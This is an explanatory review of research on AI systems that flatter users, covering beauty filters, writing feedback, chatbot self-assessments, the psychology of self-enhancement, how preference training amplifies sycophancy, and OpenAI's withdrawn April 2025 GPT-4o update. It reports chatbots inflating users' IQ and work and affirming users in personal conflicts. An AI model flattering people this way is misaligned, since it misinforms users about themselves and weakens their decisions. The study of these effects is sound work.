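# AI systems that flatter users' self-image, and the evidence of harm

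## What counts as flattery by an image, feedback or assessment tool

Many people now use software that depicts, grades or describes them. Phone cameras retouch faces, writing assistants comment on drafts, and chatbots answer questions about a user's talents and character. Some of this output is more favourable to the user than the evidence supports. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study how often this happens, why people like it, and whether it harms them.

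Here are three ordinary cases. A woman takes a selfie with a filter that narrows her jaw. A student gives a writing assistant an essay with a muddled argument, and it calls the essay excellent. A man asks a chatbot how clever he is, and it tells him he is unusually intelligent.

Examples of the last case are easy to find. In *AI has evaluated my brain*, Saad describes asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to judge his intelligence from their past chats, and it gave him an IQ of 135 to 145. *ChatGPT Knows Your IQ* reports the same range from a Reddit prompt that also asked for an "inspiring close". Only about one person in a hundred scores 135 or more on a standard test, so a tool that gave this answer to typical users would nearly always be wrong. But neither man gives a test score, and two anecdotes can't show that either estimate was too high.

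### The tools

Image tools alter or create a picture of the user. A beauty filter detects a face in a photo or live video and changes it towards a standard of attractiveness. Andrada (2025), in *Beauty Filters in Self-Perception*, likens viewing the result to looking into a distorted mirror. An image generator can change more, because it produces or edits a whole picture from a text request, a photo or both. A user can ask for a studio portrait and receive one in which the face is generated rather than photographed.

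Writing-feedback tools comment on a text or grade it. Self-assessment tools estimate something about the user, such as their personality, their intelligence, or whether they were in the right in a quarrel. Many tools of both kinds run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further by its developer to answer requests. A general chatbot becomes a self-assessment tool when someone asks it for such an estimate, even if it was not designed for that.

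Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly giving way to a user's factual mistakes. Only 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one with subtler flattery of those traits. Findings about models giving way on facts may not apply to praise and flattery. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of social affirmation.

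### A signed error

A flattering portrayal is a picture, grade or description of a user that is more favourable than the best independent estimate. As arithmetic:

error = portrayal − best independent estimate

Both ratings use the same scale, on which higher is better. A positive error is flattery, zero is accuracy, and a negative error is harshness. If a panel of examiners gives a student's essay 2 out of 5 and a writing assistant gives it 4, the error is +2.

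The sign of the error matters because a tool can be inaccurate without being flattering. A tool that marks half of all essays a point too high and the other half a point too low has an average signed error of zero, although every grade is wrong. A tool that gives everyone a 4 flatters weak writers and underrates the best ones.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure close to this one. It scores the praise in a reply (P), estimates how much praise the situation warrants (W), and counts the excess as P − W, or as zero if P is smaller. Warranted praise rises with the gap between the quality of someone's contribution and what one would expect from that person, so "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum but excessive for an engineer. Because the measure stops at zero, it can't distinguish an accurate reply from a harsh one, and so can't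 show whether a fix for flattery has made a tool too severe. The standard also depends on the person, which is right for encouragement but not for grades, since a beginner's essay can deserve both warm praise and a low grade.

For a selfie, the independent estimate can come from strangers who rate both the unedited photo and the filtered one. Their ratings are only average opinion, but they have no stake in the answer. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) collected such ratings for 462 images and found that the filter raised the median score by one point on a seven-point scale. No face scored lower after filtering, and 18 stayed the same. The faces with the lowest starting scores gained most, partly because a face already near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

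For the essay, the estimate is the grade an expert panel gives without knowing who wrote it. For intelligence, it is a score on a standardised test. More unusual claims need a specialist's judgement. FlowingData (2025) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of Allan Brooks, who became convinced through a very long exchange with ChatGPT that he had untapped mathematical genius. The relevant estimate in his case would be a mathematician's assessment of his work.

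Even the best estimate has some error. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American educators, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, which replies contained excessive praise. Their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single grade slightly above the panel's is therefore weak evidence of flattery, but the same gap across several hundred essays is strong evidence.

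Flattery seems most common where good estimates are scarcest. By Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 1.3% of replies to economics questions and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning. Anthropic ran a classifier on real conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude. The classifier, whose criteria include whether praise is proportional to the merit of the user's ideas, flagged 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because there is no objective standard for qualities such as being a thoughtful partner, claims that a tool flatters people's character will probably always be less precise than claims that it inflates their grades.

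### Where flattery stops

Putting an accurate judgement kindly is not flattery. A tool can tell the student that the opening works and the argument needs another draft, and still give the same 2 as the panel. OpenAI's guidance, as Nolan quotes it in *Fortune*, is that a model reviewing someone's work should be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

The borderline case is a reply that says only true things, listing three real strengths but leaving out the broken argument. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but deference through tone or the avoidance of critique averaged only 0.21. The signed error is a stricter test than most of those experts would apply. If a reasonable student would infer a 4 from the whole reply when the panel gave a 2, the reply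 counts as flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise treats validation as a matter of degree that becomes a problem when excessive.

Flattery is also different from agreement with a user's opinions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees has made a subtraction error, but it has flattered the user only if it adds something like "You are fantastic". A reply can also agree correctly and still flatter. In the spring of 2025, a user complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model agreed and added that noticing this meant the user was "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most". The agreement was correct, since OpenAI withdrew that version of the model for the fault the user had named, but the model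 had only one sentence of evidence for the compliment.

An AI system can flatter users by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The paper uses the term social sycophancy for affirming a user's actions, perspectives and self-image, as opposed to their explicit claims.

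The remaining case is pictures made only to impress other people. A man who slims his jaw for a dating profile knows what his jaw looks like, so the picture may mislead his matches but doesn't misinform him about himself. The case is harder if he looks at the picture every day for a year, because it can become a portrayal once he starts to treat it as information about his own face. *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?* (2023) cites a study whose participants had trouble telling an unmodified photo of their own face from one edited to have smaller features.

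### What the studies measure

A positive error is a fact about the tool's output. Harm, if there is any, shows up in the person. Researchers have looked for it in several places:

- mood, usually through ratings just after someone sees the picture or reads the reply;
- body dissatisfaction, meaning how unhappy people are with their own looks, which questionnaires measure;
- accuracy of self-knowledge, the gap between a person's own estimate and the measured result;
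- effort, such as how much people revise, practise or persist after feedback;
- treatment of others, for instance whether someone apologises after a quarrel.

The error in a user's self-knowledge can be calculated with the same subtraction as before, using the user's belief instead of the tool's output. This error can differ from the tool's error. For example, a student who dismisses an inflated "excellent" has been flattered but is no more mistaken than before.

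The list leaves out user satisfaction, although it is the easiest thing for companies to measure. Satisfaction has some value in itself, but someone who asks for a grade doesn't already know it, so they are poorly placed to judge whether it is right. People also enjoy flattery for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) attributes this to self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants.

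In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 2,405 people read replies from, or chatted with, models that either affirmed or disapproved of the user's side in a personal conflict. People rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, but were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship after receiving them.

In other studies, satisfaction changed without a detectable change in the outcome. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different standing instructions. The version told to put accuracy above agreement kept to correct answers better under repeated challenge, ending at 81.9% accuracy against 59.6% for the version without that instruction. People who discussed policy questions with it were less satisfied, at 3.76 out of 5 against 4.41. When another group used the same versions for feedback on emails, the quality of the final emails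 did not detectably differ. The accuracy and satisfaction figures come from separate tasks, and the instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its candour, so the result doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. It does show that their ratings would have been a poor guide to both accuracy and the quality of the emails.

Feeling accurately described is also a poor guide to whether a description is accurate. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants received personality scores from a chatbot conversation and from a standard questionnaire. The scores correlated only moderately, between 0.38 and 0.58 depending on the trait, yet participants rated both methods about equally accurate, at roughly 4 out of 5.

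OpenAI learned the same lesson at a much larger scale. Before it released the flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, it compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one, and the users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' reactions and released it. It began to reverse the release within days.

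### What each kind of study can show

A cross-sectional survey, which questions many people once, might find that heavy users of beauty filters are unhappier with their looks. This helps show who is affected and how many they are, but it cannot establish whether the filters cause the unhappiness. The unhappiness may have come first and led people to the filters, or long hours on social media may increase both.

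In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times. They can then see which change came first and compare each person with their own earlier answers, so lasting differences in temperament don't affect the comparison. But a single event can still change both filter use and how people feel about their face. After a break-up, for example, someone may start using filters and start disliking their face in the same month, without either causing the other.

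A randomised experiment assigns the filter by chance, so the groups are alike on average in everything else. If they then differ by more than chance would produce, the filter caused the difference. This is the best evidence of cause, but most such experiments last minutes and may be a poor guide to the effects of taking filtered selfies for years.

An experiment's result also depends on what flattery is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral group, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some of the gap they found may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) handles this better by comparing an affirming model with an impartial one and, in two of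 its studies, with one that argues back.

A null result needs similar care, because "no significant difference" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. Readers can use the margin of error to distinguish the two. In Naveed and Fain's email task, users of the accuracy-first model ended 0.03 points above users of the ordinary model on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.18. That makes a large effect on short emails unlikely, but it is little evidence about dissertations, where a writer depends on the feedback for months.

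## Why people favour flattering portrayals, and what inflated self-views do to them

People tend to see themselves generously even without flattery from software. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Epley and Whitchurch (2008) tested this by photographing volunteers and blending each face, in steps of 10% up to 50%, with either a very attractive composite face or an unattractive one. A few weeks later, the volunteers tried to pick out the real photograph from a line-up that included the blends.

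When asked to pick out their own face from versions blended to different degrees with an attractive composite face, people tended to choose one that was too attractive. The shift was modest, roughly one or two steps towards the composite. (A 10% blend is not a 10% gain in attractiveness, since the percentage only describes the mixture.) In another test, volunteers spotted their own face among other people's more quickly when it was an attractive blend. People also chose too attractive a version of a friend's face, but not of the face of someone they barely knew, so a general preference for prettier pictures can't explain the error.

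*‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, a later study of how people recognise their own enhanced faces, interprets the result as a possible case of automatic self-enhancement, partly because the bias was larger in people who scored higher on indirect measures of self-worth. The bias did not correlate with self-reported self-esteem. It may also arise because people remember a familiar face as a blend of many memories, and blended faces usually look better than single snapshots. This would also explain the result for friends' faces.

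If people remember their face as slightly more attractive than it is, a selfie lightly edited by a beauty filter could strike them as more accurate than the untouched photo. A user's impression that a selfie looks just like them is therefore weak evidence that the tool has left their face alone.

The bias may not extend to everyone. People usually remember their own eyes as larger than they are. But in *Eye size recognition of self and others among people with self-face dissatisfaction*, Ayase, Mori and Kato (2023) tested 32 students and found that greater dissatisfaction with one's face correlated strongly with remembering one's eyes as smaller. The sample is small, so this only hints that users who are unhappy with their faces start from a different picture of themselves.

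### What "better than average" proves

For traits other than looks, psychologists have mostly relied on the better-than-average effect, the finding that most people rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits. They measure it either directly, with one question such as "Compared with the average student, how honest are you?", or indirectly, by asking people to rate themselves and the average student separately and then subtracting one rating from the other. In *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) combined 291 samples totalling more than 950,000 participants and found an average gap of 0.78 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

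Most people can be better than average, so a survey in which most people say they are doesn't prove mass delusion. Suppose nine drivers in ten never have an accident and the tenth has ten. The average is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. *Illusion and Well-Being* (Taylor and Brown, 1988) treats such results as proof of delusion on the mistaken ground that it is "logically impossible for most people to be better than the average person". That is true only of the median, the person in the middle of the ranking, and many surveys don't specify whether "average" means the mean or the median.

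People may also judge themselves by different standards. A cautious driver and a quick one can both be right that they drive better than most, if the first means more safely and the second means more skilfully.

Even a well-worded survey question can show only that some people in a group overrate themselves. If 80 students in a class of 100 place themselves in the top half, at least 30 of them are wrong, but the survey doesn't show which ones. To find out whether a particular person's self-view is inflated, a researcher needs an independent estimate to compare it with, just as one does to find out whether a tool is flattering.

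Such comparisons suggest that people know their own abilities rather poorly. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found a correlation of 0.33 between self-estimated and tested cognitive ability, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-estimates correlated more strongly with test scores when the question named a clear comparison group, and more strongly for numerical ability than for general ability. However, a correlation does not measure inflation, since it would be perfect even if everyone overrated themselves by exactly 20 points.

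Comparisons with observers' ratings provide more direct evidence. In one experiment that Taylor and Brown describe, observers watched students do a group task and rated how friendly, warm and assertive each was. The students rated themselves significantly higher. So the inflation is probably real, even if the famous survey result is poor evidence for it. Both points matter when interpreting experiments in which chatbots raise people's better-than-average ratings.

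### Whether an inflated self-view is good for people

Taylor and Brown argued that an inflated self-view is often healthy. Until then, most theorists of mental health had held that healthy people see themselves accurately. Taylor and Brown pointed out that ordinary, contented people overrate their qualities, their control over events and their prospects, while people with mild depression or low self-esteem tend to see themselves in a more balanced way. They argued that these "positive illusions" support happiness, care for others and productive work, chiefly by keeping people going after setbacks.

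Most of their evidence was correlational, as they acknowledged, but they had some experimental support. People led to credit themselves for a success and blame the task for a failure reported better moods than people led to do the opposite. They also noted a possible drawback: confident people may persist at a task that can't be done. The studies they cited on this point disagree.

Colvin, Block and Funder (1995), in *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by trained examiners or friends. Those who overrated themselves had poorer social skills and worse adjustment, both five years before and five years after the comparison. In a laboratory conversation, independent judges saw them behave in ways likely to put others off.

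Robins and Beer (2001), in *Positive Illusions About the Self*, found that people who overrated their performance in a group task felt better straight afterwards. But students who entered university with an inflated view of their academic ability lost self-esteem and well-being over the following years and became less engaged with their studies. Their inflated views did not improve their grades or their chance of graduating.

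Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, tried to settle the matter by pooling 299 samples with 126,916 people. They separated personal adjustment (happiness, satisfaction with life and freedom from depression) from how other people regarded the person. These are the main correlations with self-enhancement:

| Outcome | Correlation | 95% interval |
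|---|---|---|
| Own well-being, as the person rates it | 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Own well-being, as others rate it | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| General impression on people who had never met them | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| General impression on people who already knew them | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.01 |
| Overrates own competence or drive: others see them as assertive or leading | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Overrates own competence or drive: others see them as warm or honest | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.05 |

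These correlations are all small. A correlation of 0.18 means that self-enhancement accounts for about 3% of the differences between people in well-being. But the benefit to well-being appeared in men and women, young and old, and both American and East Asian samples. It was no larger for people living through illness or disaster, which counts against the idea that illusions matter most in adversity. The results for relations with others were more mixed. Self-enhancers made a good first impression, but this advantage was absent among people who knew them, and those who overrated their competence came across as less warm.

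The meta-analysis also gives a reason to distrust some of the findings that link self-enhancement to poor adjustment. Suppose a researcher measures self-enhancement by subtracting friends' ratings of a student from the student's own, then asks the same friends how well adjusted the student is. If the friends dislike the student, they will give low ratings on both, making the student look like a self-enhancer and maladjusted. The method itself therefore creates a negative correlation between self-enhancement and adjustment. Studies with this design found a correlation of −0.17 for personal adjustment, compared with 0.12 in the other studies that used outside raters. Zuckerman and Knee raised this objection to Colvin, Block and Funder's work in 1996.

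It doesn't refute Robins and Beer, who compared students' beliefs with their academic records. The evidence here conflicts. Dufner and colleagues pooled ten studies that followed people over time and found that self-enhancement predicted slightly better adjustment later (a standardised effect of 0.14). However, they did not examine grades or effort, so their result does not refute the finding that overconfident students disengage from their work.

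### Two later challenges

The first challenge comes from the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who objects on the blog Replication Index that most of the pooled studies correlate self-ratings with other self-ratings. People who rate their talents favourably will probably rate their happiness favourably too, and this habit alone would produce a positive correlation. He and Hyunji Kim collected ratings from 458 families, each a student and both parents. They estimated each person's general tendency to rate themselves favourably, and found no significant relation between it and the level of well-being on which all three family members agreed. They did find a relation, and a much stronger one, with people's ratings of their own well-being.

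Schimmack's claim that there is no scientific evidence for Taylor and Brown's view seems too strong. Outside raters saw a small benefit in the meta-analysis, and in the six sounder studies that used mental health experts the correlation was 0.25, although those studies covered only 681 people. His milder verdict in Replication Index's *How to Build a Monster Model of Well-Being* (2021), that any effect is small at best, is hard to dispute.

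The second challenge matters more for flattering software. A person who rates their own intelligence at 8 out of 10 may be happy because the rating is too high, or just because it is high. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, set out to separate the two. The idea can be written as a regression:

well-being = a + b × (self-view) + c × (measured ability)

If overrating oneself makes people happier, happiness should rise with self-view (b is positive) and fall with ability (c is negative), because among people with the same opinion of themselves, the less able ones overrate themselves more. If only a positive self-view matters, b should be positive and c about zero. Most earlier work could not distinguish these cases, because the gap between self-view and ability also grows whenever self-view rises.

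Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, applied a fuller version of this test to five studies with 2,823 people, using measured reasoning ability and vocabulary. For most outcomes, the best predictor was how positive the self-view was. They found a few effects of inflation itself, but little support for the idea that accuracy is healthiest or that slight exaggeration is.

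Schneider, Lösch and colleagues (2022), in *How Self-Concept, Competence, and Their Fit or Misfit Predict Educational Achievement, Well-Being*, followed 6,086 German pupils from about age ten for up to four years. They accounted for each child's class, because an average reader in a weak class has good reason to feel like a strong one. Pupils' opinion of their own ability predicted later well-being better than their actual competence did, but competence was the better predictor of later achievement. The mismatch between the two generally added less to the predictions than either did alone.

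Taylor and Brown were probably right that people who think well of themselves tend to feel well, but probably wrong that the illusion is what makes them feel well. People with a high and accurate opinion of themselves seem to do about as well emotionally as people whose high opinion is mistaken, and they seem to do better at school.

### People who distrust praise

William Swann's self-verification theory gives a reason to doubt that flattering software would please all its users. Swann argued that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-view makes life predictable and keeps dealings with other people smooth. Praise satisfies both this wish and the wish to hear good things in people who think highly of themselves, but the two wishes conflict in people with a low opinion of themselves.

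Taylor and Brown give the example of a woman who thinks she is shy and seeks out feedback that she is. They cite evidence that when feedback doesn't fit people's view of themselves, they look harder at the motives and credibility of whoever gave it, and so tend to discount it. They did not think this damaged their theory, because most people think well of themselves on most things, so confirmation is usually pleasant. That is a fair claim about averages, but it doesn't help predict how the minority who think less well of themselves will react.

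Swann's experiments suggest that people with low self-views have mixed reactions to praise. In a 1987 study, he and his colleagues gave favourable or unfavourable feedback to people who thought poorly of their social skills. These people felt better after the favourable feedback but judged the unfavourable feedback more accurate. In 1990 his group asked people to choose between an evaluator who had rated them well and one who had rated them badly. People with low self-views chose the favourable evaluator when rushed or distracted, and the unfavourable one when they had time to think.

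No one ran these studies with software in mind, but they lead to some fairly definite predictions:

- A user with low self-esteem may enjoy a compliment from a chatbot, and even rate the reply highly, without believing it.
- The users most likely to believe inflated praise are those who already think well of themselves, and they have the least need of it.
- A beautified portrait may please an unhappy user for a moment and then seem to be a picture of somebody else.
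- A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear could end up agreeing with a user's harsh view of themselves, which would be sycophancy without flattery.

The effect of flattery depends heavily on whether users treat the software as a credible judge. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no reason to be polite may accept praise from it that they would dismiss from a friend. Users will probably discount the praise more if they have noticed that the chatbot praises everybody.

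### When the software does the inflating

Sedikides and Gregg (2008) distinguish four levels of self-enhancement: an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive. They draw a comparison with eating, where having finished a meal differs from being hungry. Nearly all the research on well-being concerns the trait, comparing people who habitually overrate themselves with people who don't. A filter or a chatbot might produce the effect, an inflated self-view, in someone who has neither the habit nor the temperament that usually comes with it.

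It is risky to assume that flattery from an AI would bring the benefits associated with habitual self-enhancement. Habitual self-enhancers may be happier because of their self-view, or a cheerful temperament may produce both. Studies that follow people over time help a little, but Dufner and colleagues note that several also found that well-being predicted later self-enhancement. If temperament is the cause, an AI that raised a gloomy person's opinion of themselves would not make them happier. Laboratory experiments, including those on praise and effort, do manipulate feedback, but they seldom track what people still believe months later.

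The harms of inflated self-views don't carry over neatly to AI flattery either. Self-enhancers who strike others as cold may do so because they boast, and a student who privately believes a chatbot's praise of an essay need not boast to anyone. The risk Robins and Beer found among students seems most likely to carry over, because it depends on what people believe about themselves, not how they act around others. Someone who plans a degree or a career around an ability they don't have will face the same exams wherever the belief came from.

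It is also unclear whether software can change a self-view for long. Taylor and Brown cite a review of about 50 studies that found little evidence that other people's evaluations consistently change how people see themselves. They also describe "cognitive drift", in which a belief changes sharply after feedback and then returns to where it was. They were describing negative feedback, but the effect of a compliment could fade in the same way. One flattering reply is therefore unlikely to change a self-view much. However, those studies dealt with occasional feedback from people, whereas software can praise someone's work or retouch their face every day.

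## How training on user satisfaction produces flattery

Developers train chatbots and image generators partly on people's judgements of the output. If people like flattering output even slightly better than accurate output, this training can make flattery far more common, although nobody asked for it. The mathematics is fairly simple, but it is harder to say how much of the flattery in real chatbots arises this way, and some of the newest studies dispute the usual explanation.

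### The training loop

The language model behind a chatbot usually goes through three stages of training. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It then learns to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the third stage, preference training, developers adjust it to produce answers that people like. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard form of this third stage:

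1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model converts scores into predicted choices with this formula:

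P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time. The formula has no term for accuracy. If people choose an answer because it compliments them, the compliment raises its score just as a correct fact would.

The third step maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × drift

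Drift is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The number β sets the price of drift. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When β is small, modest differences in score produce very large differences in probability.

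Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student asks for comments on an essay and the starting model flatters in 20% of its replies. Flattering and accurate replies are otherwise equally good, but flattery adds 0.4 to the reward. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.60, the flattering reply wins about 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, training on this mild preference multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, raising them from 0.25 to about 13.7. The share of flattering replies rises from 20% to about 93%.

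The outcome is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Bonus for flattery | Comparisons that flattery wins | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 60% | 27% | 93% |
| +0.1 | 52% | 22% | 40% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 17% | 3% |

In the last row, where people mildly prefer candour, the same loop nearly eliminates flattery. The formula describes an idealised end point, and real training stops short of it.

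*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result about this loop, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Roughly, training makes a behaviour more common when the starting model's high-scoring answers show it more often than its other answers do. If the starting model almost never flatters in some situation, training has little to amplify. Even when people usually prefer the sycophantic answer, training may not make sycophancy more common, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many slight preferences.

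They then looked for the effect in public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one, and for each question generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the top-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. The experiment dealt with facts, and the results may be different for praise.

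### What people's choices reward

The evidence on real preference data starts with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, similar to the case of the student's essay, they asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments usually became more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

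The text was the same each time, so the favourable and unfavourable comments can't both have been accurate. But no expert graded the texts, so the experiment couldn't show which comments were wrong. It measured only whether the comments were more positive, which may partly reflect tact towards an author. The authorship was also invented, since other language models had written the arguments and poems.

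To test whether preference data could explain this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but even an effect that small can matter. In the illustrative example, a 56% win rate would raise the share of flattering replies from 20% to about 74%.

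Sharma and colleagues' tests of training gave mixed results. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on texts and repeated users' mistakes more often. But some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

They also wrote persuasive answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher still, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also preferred the correction less reliably on harder misconceptions, even though the misconceptions weren't their own.

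In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded 41,783 cases from three datasets, separating warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

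That conclusion is only partly convincing. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, almost the same rate as in the illustrative example, so a small gap in the data doesn't necessarily mean a small effect after training. Their better argument is that preferences for unwarranted agreement differed between datasets. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. For unsupported claims that users made about themselves, the category closest to flattery, only Community Alignment had enough cases to analyse, and its annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points.

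Some of the pressure toward flattery may come from using AI models in place of human raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion and rewrote the answers to be more sycophantic. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models trained on human choices did so at a similar rate. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore reward flattery even if the raters had not.

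Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

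### Whether preference training is the main source

Most of this research assumes that sycophancy enters during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked by testing three open models after each stage of training. They used three benchmarks, which cover giving way on facts, echoing opinions, and protecting a user's self-image when giving advice. These are the scores on the third, where higher means more sycophantic:

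| Model | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came from training on example answers. Across all nine combinations of model and benchmark, models trained only to imitate examples already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' tastes do.

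This is strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic with little preference training, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because the three models are small and their makers did not train them on the reactions of hundreds of millions of users. The example answers may also reflect other people's preferences indirectly. OpenAI, for instance, says that its examples come from humans or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to flatter through preference training.

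### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the update, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result.

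In its second account, from 2 May, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

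The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives flattery a bonus of −0.2. With β = 0.1, the share of flattering replies falls from 20% to about 3%. If thumbs-up data then adds 0.3, the net bonus is +0.1 and the share rises to about 40%. Even a weak new signal can therefore increase flattery if the penalty it has to outweigh is small.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The company trusted a small trial with users over the doubts of some expert testers, who had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

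OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

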